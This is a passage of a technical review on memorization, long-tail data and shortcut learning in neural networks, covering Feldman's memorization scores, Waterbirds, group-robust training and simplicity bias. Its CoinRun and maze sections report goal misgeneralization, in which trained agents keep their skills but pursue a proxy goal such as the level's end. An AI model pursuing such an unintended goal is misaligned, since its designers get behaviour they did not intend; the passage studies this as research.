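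In one of Feldman's cases, applied here to 1,000 training photographs with two possible labels, half of all photographs come from 500 subpopulations that each have a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 subpopulations that each have a frequency of 1 in a million. About 684 of the training photographs will each be the only one from its subpopulation, with 184 from the more common subpopulations and 500 from the rarer ones. That makes τ₁ about 184/684 of 1/1,000, or 0.00027.

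A learner that fits every training photograph and guesses on kinds it has not seen gets 34% of new photographs wrong. A learner that does not fit one-off photographs has to guess on those kinds too and gets half of the 684 wrong. This adds 342 × 0.00027, or 9 percentage points, to its error rate, for a total of 43%. Of the 684 labels, 500 are nearly useless, but the learner has to memorize them all because it cannot identify the 184 useful ones.

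A more realistic assumption is that the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 photographs, about 17% of the photographs are one-offs, and getting one wrong adds about 0.47/n to the error rate. A ten-category classifier that does not fit these one-offs has an error rate about 7 points above the best possible rate of around 15%. This increase nearly disappears if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n.

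Ignoring a one-off photograph still lowers accuracy when some labels are wrong, though by less. If 10% of labels are random, the classifier loses at least 90% as much accuracy as it would with correct labels, because the photograph's label is still the best guess available. But if a photograph of a common kind is mislabelled, the classifier can infer the right label from similar photographs, and memorizing the wrong one can make it less accurate.

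The theorem also assumes that one labelled photograph improves the learner's answers on others of its kind. This assumption and the long tail of frequencies are both plausible for photographs, but the theorem does not prove either. According to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

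### Measuring memorization and influence

Feldman defined a memorization score for each training photograph i:

mem(i) = P(right on i, trained with i) − P(right on i, trained without i)

The probabilities are over repeated training runs. If networks recognize a fallen bottle in 95% of runs that include its photograph and in 20% of runs that leave it out, its score is 0.75. An influence score makes the same comparison for a test photograph j:

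infl(i, j) = P(right on j, trained with i) − P(right on j, trained without i)

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained each network on a random 70% of the photographs, because leaving out one photograph at a time would take millions of training runs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, so each photograph was in about 1,400 of the training sets and missing from about 600. They trained 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 categories, and another 4,000 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They recorded whether the networks' answers were right, but not how confident the networks were.

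ImageNet photographs with memorization scores near zero were mostly typical, while those with scores near one were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of the photographs had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by 2.6 points. Memorized photographs therefore contribute slightly more to test accuracy than average, though the mislabelled ones probably reduce that contribution.

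Feldman and Zhang used influence scores to test the theory more directly. They looked for pairs of training and test images from the same category in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images strongly influenced | 1,462 | 888 | 33 |
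| Share of the test set | 2.9% | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| Influenced by just one training image | 1,298 | 774 | 31 |

They then removed all the influential training images from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. As the theory predicts, memorizing these images had helped the network almost exclusively on others of the same kind.

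Some of these pairs are artefacts. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or came from one set of photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs usually looked very similar without coming from the same set. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, called it "suggestive, but not definitive" on the long-tail hypothesis. That seems fair, since the experiments show that memorized images help but cannot rule out that another learner could do as well without them.

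Models with fixed features, such as those for the league table and the random facts, provide only limited evidence about whole networks. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer 4,000 times on random subsets. Only 38 images had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen layers had already been trained on every image and placed the unusual ones close to the rest of their category, so the last layer had little left to memorize.

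*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) disputes that Feldman's score measures memorization. On CIFAR-100, it found no correlation between the score and how accurately a network could predict random labels for the same images. It argues that the score instead measures generalization, meaning whether a network can classify an image correctly after training on only the other images. This is largely correct, because networks fit nearly all their training images, so the first term in the score is usually close to 1 and the score depends mostly on the second. But Feldman's argument only requires the score to identify labels that a network has to see in training to get right, and it does that however the network stores them.

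Other recent work approximates the memorization score with less computation or extends the theory. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) computes a geometric measure from one trained network and finds that it falls as the memorization score rises. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples also help with new combinations of familiar parts. In its experiment with a rare digit, each of the ten most strongly memorized examples appeared exactly once in training.

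### From regular to exceptional

Jiang and colleagues' consistency score ranks images by how well networks classify them when they are left out of training. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained 2,000 networks at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and averaged each image's held-out accuracy over the sizes. At any one size, this accuracy is roughly one minus the memorization score. The highest-ranked images are close-ups that resemble many others in their category. The lowest-ranked are mislabelled images, ambiguous ones, and unusual ones like the fallen bottle and the burning forest.

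Even networks trained on 90% of the data classified some of the lowest-ranked images correctly less often than chance, and the ambiguous ones became more likely to be misclassified as the training set grew. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who start saying "goed" as they hear more English. But children and the 1986 verb network had already been exposed to "went", whereas the images these networks got wrong were not in their training data.

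Networks tend to learn training images with higher consistency scores sooner. Jiang and colleagues tracked the probability a network assigned to the correct label, averaged over training so far. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between this average and the consistency score reached about 0.9. Consistent images reinforce one another during training, as the bundled properties did in Rogers and McClelland's network. Stopping training early would therefore leave errors mainly on unusual images, much as it did on penguins in the linear networks.

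The optimizer affects how strong this order is. With ordinary gradient descent and a high initial learning rate, the network barely learned the lowest-scoring images at first. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the network learned the groups at more similar speeds but reached a lower test accuracy (93.0% against 95.1%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that learning the strongest regularities first gives a network a better foundation. The results for linear networks trained with Muon fit this explanation, but a comparison of two optimizers cannot rule out others.

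### What a compressed network loses

If classifying rare kinds depends on memorization, limiting memorization should reduce accuracy on them most. Feldman calculates that, with ten categories and 5,000 subpopulations, capping the memorization score at 0.5 would add about 1.5 points of error for a group with 50,000 training examples and about 3.5 points for an equally varied group with 10,000. The same reasoning applies to minority groups defined by, for example, a photograph's background. Feldman also cites a network that read house numbers with 92.8% accuracy after normal training and 82.7% after training with a privacy method that limits the effect of any one example.

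Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested pruning, which shrinks a network by setting its smallest weights to zero. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. Removing 90% of the weights reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But in 637 of the 1,000 categories, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the losses were much larger than the gains.

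The most common answer among the full networks differed from the most common answer among the pruned ones on 5,136 test photographs, about 10% of the test set. Even the full networks classified only 40% of these photographs correctly. Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 photographs, without telling them which ones the full and pruned networks had answered differently.

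| Description | Answer changed | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20% | 9% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59% | 40% |
| Category very similar to others, such as two kinds of crab | 44% | 9% |
| Painting, cartoon or sculpture of the object | 6% | 3% |
| Blurred, black-and-white or otherwise degraded | 14% | 14% |

Many of these photographs are ambiguous rather than exceptional. Some are probably near-ties, where any small change to the network would change the answer. Storing the weights at half the usual precision lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, yet the networks' most common answer changed on 2,019 photographs. The pruned networks' additional changes are more likely to reflect a real loss, but the study did not show that the new answers followed what is usual for some category. It compared answers instead of confidences because neural networks' output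 probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

### Overconfidence on atypical images

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, measured confidence directly, as the output probability of the network's top answer. They define the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max over y of log P(x | y),

where P(x | y) is how likely category y is to produce that input. An image is atypical if it would be unusual in every category. To estimate this, the researchers took the activity of the layer just before the output and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each category.

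They divided the ImageNet test photographs into fifths by atypicality. For ResNet-152, a large classifier of the time, calibration error rose steadily from 2.9 points in the most typical fifth to 8.4 in the most atypical. The networks were also less accurate on atypical photographs. Lower accuracy alone would not make them overconfident, but their answers on atypical photographs were right less often than similarly confident answers on typical ones. The comparison is fair because atypicality depends only on the input.

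Yuksekgonul and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression on bell-shaped data. The classifier is overconfident on average, and more so for inputs far from the centre and with fewer training examples. Roughly, noise in a limited sample makes the fitted weights too large, and this excess has a greater effect on extreme inputs.

The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's logits by the same number. The researchers replaced it with a correction that depends on atypicality:

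log P_new(y | x) = φ(a(x)) × log P(y | x) + S_y + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor φ is a quadratic function of atypicality, and S_y raises or lowers each category's score. Both come from a separate set of labelled images. With two categories and equal values of S_y, a φ of 0.5 halves the logit, so 97% confidence becomes 85%. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

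| Network and photographs | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Atypicality correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, most typical fifth | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-18, most atypical fifth | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-152, most typical fifth | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-152, most atypical fifth | 8.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

For ResNet-18, temperature scaling helped with atypical photographs but made calibration worse on typical ones. The new correction worked for both.

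These errors are far smaller than the 97-point gap for flightless birds in the one-weight network. One reason is that a fifth of ImageNet is a very broad group, and many atypical photographs in it are easy to recognize. Another is that the definition does not treat a bottle that looks exactly like a typical vase as atypical, because it would be usual in the vase category. The measure therefore misses exceptions that closely resemble another category, where we expect the most confident errors.

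Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found overconfidence on rare categories in networks trained on far fewer images of some categories than others. This evidence is weaker because they grouped test images by true category, which is the answer the network had to predict, and tested on equal numbers from every category. Even a network that had correctly learned how rare a category was in training would look overconfident under those conditions.

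### Rare or mislabelled?

A high memorization score can mean that an image is a rare but genuine member of its category or that its label is wrong. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, describes the two as statistically indistinguishable during training. Removing the most exceptional images can therefore raise or lower accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues removed the most exceptional images from a collection of house numbers, accuracy improved at first, then fell after about 10,000 removals. The wrong labels were mostly among the images ranked most exceptional, with rare but valid images ranked just after them. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing exceptional images was no better than removing random ones.

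Tests with randomly changed labels can make wrong labels look easier to find than they are in most standard collections. Jiang and colleagues assigned random labels to 25% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Of the 25% of training images that the network learned most slowly, more than 95% had random labels. *Integrated Influence* (2025) also tests its method on randomly changed labels. It flags images by how much each one influences the network's answer for that same image, a measure closely related to the memorization score. Random changes usually affect ordinary images, whose many correctly labelled neighbours help reveal the error. According to Feldman, the wrong labels in most standard collections are on relatively atypical images, which have few such neighbours.

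*APEX* (2026) cites earlier evidence that uncertainty about atypical but valid images can be reduced, often with more examples, while uncertainty from noise cannot, and that networks learn atypical and noisy images differently. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a difference to find wrong labels in four collections of medical images. During training, the network's uncertainty falls steadily for correctly labelled images but stays relatively high for mislabelled ones. A rare, valid image may also stay uncertain for a long time, so a doctor would still need to check the flagged images before anyone deleted them.

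Wrong labels can also come in groups. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), a tool for inspecting a network's internal activity, revealed two clusters among 50 ImageNet photographs labelled "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, and one of the clusters consisted of tigers. Within that category, the tigers look like a legitimate subpopulation, and more of them would strengthen that impression. The mistake is apparent because ImageNet has a separate tiger category.

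Knowledge from outside the training set can also help a network tell useful unusual examples from useless ones. Li and colleagues found their method particularly effective with CLIP, a network already trained on captioned images. Feldman's argument that a learner cannot make this distinction applies to a learner that has only the training set. A network already trained on thousands of other tiger photographs is better able to judge an unusual one.

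## Birds on the wrong background and coins in the wrong place

Memorizing an unusual photograph mostly affected image classifiers' answers about a few similar photographs. An exception matters far more when two rules fit all the other training data, because it is then the only evidence of which rule is right. Researchers have deliberately created this situation with bird photographs and a video game. In the photographs, nearly every waterbird has water behind it, so a network can classify a photograph by the bird or by the background. In the game, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level, so it can learn to go to the coin or to the end.

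### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, a network may recognize cows in a meadow but not on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

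Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere it did no better than guessing. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three also work on new pictures of the same kind, so only pictures for which the rules give different answers can show which one a network has learned.

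Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule, so the network's inductive bias determined which rule it learned. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have used position in this way. The stars and moons are an extreme case because the training set contained no exceptions, whereas the bird photographs contain a few.

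### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds and the same share of landbirds have the matching background.

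| Group | Training images | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | right |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | wrong |

The background usually matches the bird, but the training set includes 240 exceptions. Because landbirds are more common, a forest is stronger evidence of a landbird than water is of a waterbird. Landbirds appear in 98.4% of the training images with a forest, while waterbirds appear in 85% of those with water. To outweigh the forest, the bird's appearance would have to be more than 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird.

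Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, until it got every training image right. It was then right on 97.3% of new images in the same proportions, but on only 60.0% of those in the worst of the four groups. A network that used only the background would score 95% on average and zero on both groups of exceptions, so this one used both the bird and the background. The researchers measured accuracy but not confidence.

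### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, and 56 images out of 4,795 barely affect an average. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimized the loss of whichever group was doing worst, a method called *group distributionally robust optimization*, or group-robust training for short. It gives each group g a weight q, and after each training example it updates the weight of that example's group:

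q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss)

Here η is a step size. The method then rescales the weights to add up to one and multiplies the change to the network by q_g. Groups with a high loss therefore gain influence until their loss falls. The method requires a group label for every training image, but not for new images.

This alone helped only somewhat on Waterbirds, and not at all on a collection of celebrity photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women. The network could fit every training image, so the loss was close to zero in all groups, leaving little to reweight. The method worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit, either by penalizing large weights 10,000 times more strongly than usual or by stopping after one pass through the data.

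| Training on Waterbirds | Worst group, training images | Worst group, new images | Average, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| Group-robust | 100% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Group-robust, strong penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Group-robust, stopped early | 74.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

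Regularization had opposite effects on the two kinds of training. When it kept ordinary training from fitting every example, the network failed to fit the exceptions, much as the linear network with weight decay failed to fit the flightless birds. Average accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal these errors. Group-robust training could not neglect a small group, so it had to find a rule that worked for all four groups. A further adjustment that required lower training loss on smaller groups raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% and lowered the average to 93.7%.

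The small fall in the average is expected, because a background that matches the bird 95% of the time is useful evidence as long as new pictures follow the same pattern. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that this kind of trade-off exists in a simpler setting, where relying on the shortcut can improve performance on data like the training data.

### Larger networks and memorized exceptions

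A larger network can make more errors on new examples of the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested the effect of size with training that gave all four groups equal total weight. For Waterbirds, they passed the output of a fixed image network through a layer of random units and trained only the final weights. With 90 random units, the model misclassified 17.7% of the worst group's training images and 26.6% of that group's new images. Models with enough units to fit every training image misclassified at least 42.4% of the group's new images. For the celebrity photographs, the researchers trained whole networks, and the worst group's error on new images rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to more than 60% for wide ones. Average error fell as the models grew in both cases.

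The large models had memorized the exceptions without learning what the exceptions had in common. Feldman's argument for memorization rested on the assumption that memorizing one labelled photograph helps a model classify others of its kind. That assumption largely failed for waterbirds in forests, because the models' general rule still relied on the forest background.

Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend towards whichever solution requires the least memorization. A model that uses the background has to memorize the 240 exceptions, while one that uses the bird has to memorize every picture in which the bird is hard to identify. If there are more than 240 of those pictures, using the background requires less memorization. Their simulations support this explanation. Larger models stopped doing worse than smaller ones on the worst group when the researchers replaced the shortcut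 with noise, and did better on it when all the groups were the same size.

This explanation also predicts that discarding ordinary examples will help, because doing so makes the shortcut less useful. In Waterbirds, keeping 56 images from each group would leave only 224, less than 5% of the data. A large model trained on such a balanced subset did about as well as a small model trained on everything. Size is harmful only in combination with reweighting. Models of every size did badly on the worst group without reweighting.

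### Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies a gull in a forest may have failed to learn what gulls look like, or it may have learned this but given more weight to the forest. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested networks on the same birds against a plain grey background to distinguish these possibilities.

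| Training birds with a matching background | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without exceptions recognized the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's logits for a whole picture were close to the sum of its logits for the background alone and the bird alone. Suppose a forest adds 3 to the logit for "landbird" and a gull subtracts 2. The total is 1, so the network predicts "landbird" with 73% confidence, although on a grey background it would predict "waterbird" with 88% confidence.

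If the problem is only how the network weighs its evidence, retraining the last layer should fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, about as high as with group-robust training, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. This is some of the clearest evidence that a regularity can override correct information inside a network, because the unchanged layers already contained the information needed to correct the answers.

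These networks, however, had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they may have learned to recognize gulls before training on Waterbirds. The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half, such as a car or a truck. The bottom half always determined the right answer. When the digit always matched it too, the networks relied on the digit and got every picture in the worst mismatched group wrong. A new last layer could still identify the bottom half when it showed other digits or clothing, but not reliably when it showed cars and trucks. If 1% or 5% of the training pictures were mismatched, the networks represented even the cars and trucks about as well as networks trained without the digit. A few exceptions can therefore change what a network represents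 even when they do not fully change its answers.

Retraining the last layer is only a partial remedy. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognize objects by texture, whereas people use shape. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified it by shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical images and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the networks susceptible to shortcuts.

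### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right next to a wall. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

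Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It reached the coin in 59.13% of them. In the rest, it missed the coin, or died or got stuck before reaching it. A player that only ran and jumped to the right reached the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues, who scored levels differently, made a comparison that suggests the coin may have influenced the agent slightly, since their agent took the coin somewhat more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

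Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, such as falling into a pit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin example to illustrate that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the designers specify the goal perfectly.

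The agent has a policy that chooses its moves and a critic that predicts future reward, and the two had learned different shortcuts. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, where the coin had stood in training. The rules "run right" and "get to the wall" both fit every training level.

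In similar games, the agents' errors also followed whatever had gone with the reward in training:

- An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent rewarded for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce, went out of its way to collect every key when there were twice as many keys as chests.

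### How many exceptions are enough

The CoinRun agent had seen no exceptions in training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, however, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.

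Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of exceptions from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 in three maze games. In a game with cheese usually in the corner, and in one with keys and chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were exceptions. In a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The share of exceptions a network needs therefore depends on the task, and the 2% that worked in CoinRun may not be enough elsewhere.

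Their theory explains why a few exceptions may not be enough. If each level's reward ranges from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the levels are exceptions, an agent that always goes to the corner has an average reward at most α below the best possible, because it does perfectly on the other levels. Training always stops a little short of the best possible average, and if it can stop as much as α short, it can produce the corner-seeking agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since which agent training produces also depends on inductive bias.

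These agents failed differently from the large Waterbirds models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated new levels throughout training, so the agents had little chance to memorize the exceptional levels. They lost the reward on those levels, which were too rare to lower the average reward much.

The researchers' remedy is to train on levels where the agent's *regret* is high, meaning that it earns much less than the best possible player would. Like group-robust training, this focuses training on the worst cases, but it doesn't require anyone to label the exceptions in advance. In the game with cheese in the corner, when 1% of levels were exceptions, every version of the method produced the right goal where ordinary training had failed. The most advanced version, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was an exception.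 In most real tasks, nobody can calculate that reward exactly. When the same version had to estimate it in the game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal without using any rewarded exceptions. Their proprietary method compared the training levels with 50 new levels that gave no reward, and derived two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The training levels did not show which goal was intended, so a person chose the coin. After training on that goal, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of levels.

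### Why the background and the end of the level?

The most common explanation is *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn simple rules over complicated ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested it with artificial data, measuring each feature's complexity by the number of cuts needed to separate the two categories. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first was positive for one category and negative for the other, so it needed one cut. The values of each of the other 49 fell into five bands that alternated between the categories, so each needed four. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to classify every example correctly.

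Shah and colleagues shuffled some of the numbers between examples to see which ones the networks used. The networks did no better than guessing when the simple number was shuffled, but their accuracy didn't change when all 49 complicated ones were. The networks could learn the complicated numbers, since they got every answer right once the researchers removed the simple one.

In another version, the simple number predicted the right answer only 95% of the time, while the complicated ones, now with seven bands, still predicted it every time. The networks relied on the simple number anyway and got about 95% of new examples right. They got more than 98% of their training examples right, so they must have memorized many of the exceptions, as the large Waterbirds models did.

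*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) showed that simplicity in this sense cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers gave networks two features that were equally simple, since each was best used with a single straight cut. One predicted the category 90% of the time and the other 85%, but they made the weaker feature 64 times as large in the input. The networks relied on the weaker feature far more than an ideal classifier would. Enlarging a feature raises what the paper calls its *availability*, meaning how easily a network can extract it. Linear networks had almost no bias toward the more available feature, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce one, and deeper networks were more biased.

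A ResNet-18 shown pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square likewise favoured the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable clue. This fits Waterbirds well, since the background usually covers more of the picture than the bird does.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may also favour goals they can achieve more often. For instance, keys turn up more regularly than opened chests, so "collect keys" may be easier to learn. The keys experiment is consistent with this but does not isolate the effect of frequency, because collecting keys may also be a simpler task than opening chests.

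The bias also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages of handwritten digits and photographs. Changing only the activation function, the formula that each hidden unit applies to its input, shifted the networks' preference towards one part of the collage or another. Gradient descent therefore does not make the usual preference inevitable, although the networks still came to rely mainly on simple features after enough training. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes the bias as present even before training and finds that its role differs between image tasks. The bias can also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that, even with balanced data, networks can perform worse on one group than another if that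 group is more complex for the network.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) make the simplicity account more precise by treating learning as compression. The best rule is the one that minimizes its own length plus the length of whatever it leaves unexplained. Suppose a rule about birds takes 1,000 more bits to write down than a rule about backgrounds, but makes no errors. If 5% of images are exceptions, the background rule leaves about 0.29 bits unexplained per image, so the bird rule gives a shorter total after about 3,500 images. With 2% exceptions, this takes about 7,100 images, and with none, the background rule gives the shorter total however large the data set is. On a partly artificial benchmark, they found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

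This account explains well why exceptions matter so much, but it does not obviously explain why a network should rely more on the larger of two equally simple shapes. Defining "simple" to include size would make the word mean little more than "whatever networks rely on". It seems more likely that networks have several biases, which often favor the same features because backgrounds and walls are large and always present as well as simple.

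### Why confidence gives no warning

When two rules both fit the training data, a network can be very confident in the wrong one. In the bird network with one shared weight, confidence settled at 1 − e, where e was the share of exceptions. If there are no exceptions, confidence keeps rising towards 100%, because the wrong rule, or shortcut, never produces a training error that would raise the loss. Tests on similar data will then show excellent calibration, because the shortcut also gives correct answers on that data.

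A network may stay just as confident when the shortcut and the intended feature disagree. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, shuffling the 49 complicated numbers made them contradict the simple one in many examples, yet the networks' logits stayed essentially the same. The networks did not use the complicated numbers, so the conflict could not lower their confidence. The Waterbirds networks did use the bird, so a conflict should lower their confidence somewhat, as in the example of the gull in the forest.

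Results from a CoinRun agent are similar. The agent's critic predicts future reward, and this prediction is the closest thing the agent has to confidence in its situation, though it is not a probability. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

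Combining the answers of several networks does not help much either if they all share the same bias. Shah and colleagues tried this with independently trained networks, and the combination still used none of the complicated features. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) examines a related problem in language models. It varies the strength of misleading correlations and tests whether methods that detect false answers from confidence, consistency or the model's internal state remain reliable.

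### Shortcuts in language models and their agents

Larger and more varied training sets have not removed shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures, using 124 misleading patterns from real images. Even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Training on artificial examples helped them with patterns they had not seen before, which suggests models can learn to use more of a scene. The training also made them somewhat worse overall, much as retraining did on Waterbirds.

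Language models can also learn to associate a grammatical structure with a topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models relied on these associations and did worse when a familiar structure appeared with a different topic. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because the researchers could not confirm what those models had trained on. They also did not test models that reason before answering, as most leading models now do.

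*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) studied how training meant to defend language models against attacks affects agents. Earlier work had found that such training can teach a model to react to superficial features, such as certain trigger words or the position of text. The consequences were worse in agents that work through many steps. Some got caught in loops of repeated attempts, and some failed at the first step, before they had read anything that could have been an attack. Unlike the CoinRun agent, these agents lost their skills.

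Because confidence does not reveal a shortcut, researchers have to look for one directly. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to suggest superficial patterns in a classifier's training texts. It turns each suggestion into a small piece of code that checks texts for the pattern, then edits texts to see whether the pattern changes the classifier's answer. The edits create the exceptions that the training data lacked. The method can miss a shortcut that the language model never suggests, and a pattern as subtle as the layout of the stars and moons might be hard to identify from a sample.

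## Rare facts displaced by common ones in language models

A language model may answer a question about a rare fact with a related common one. For example, text that mentions North Korea and fame is mostly about the country's leader, so a model may name him when asked for a famous North Korean singer. This is overgeneralization if the model had learned the name of a North Korean singer and the common fact displaced it. If it never learned one, it is only guessing. The first large studies of rare facts measured only whether answers were right, so they could not separate these two cases.

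### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of training documents that supported each answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, their software counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This measure is rough, since in a sample of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. It still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, was right 25% of the time when about ten documents supported the answer and more than 55% of the time when about 10,000 did.

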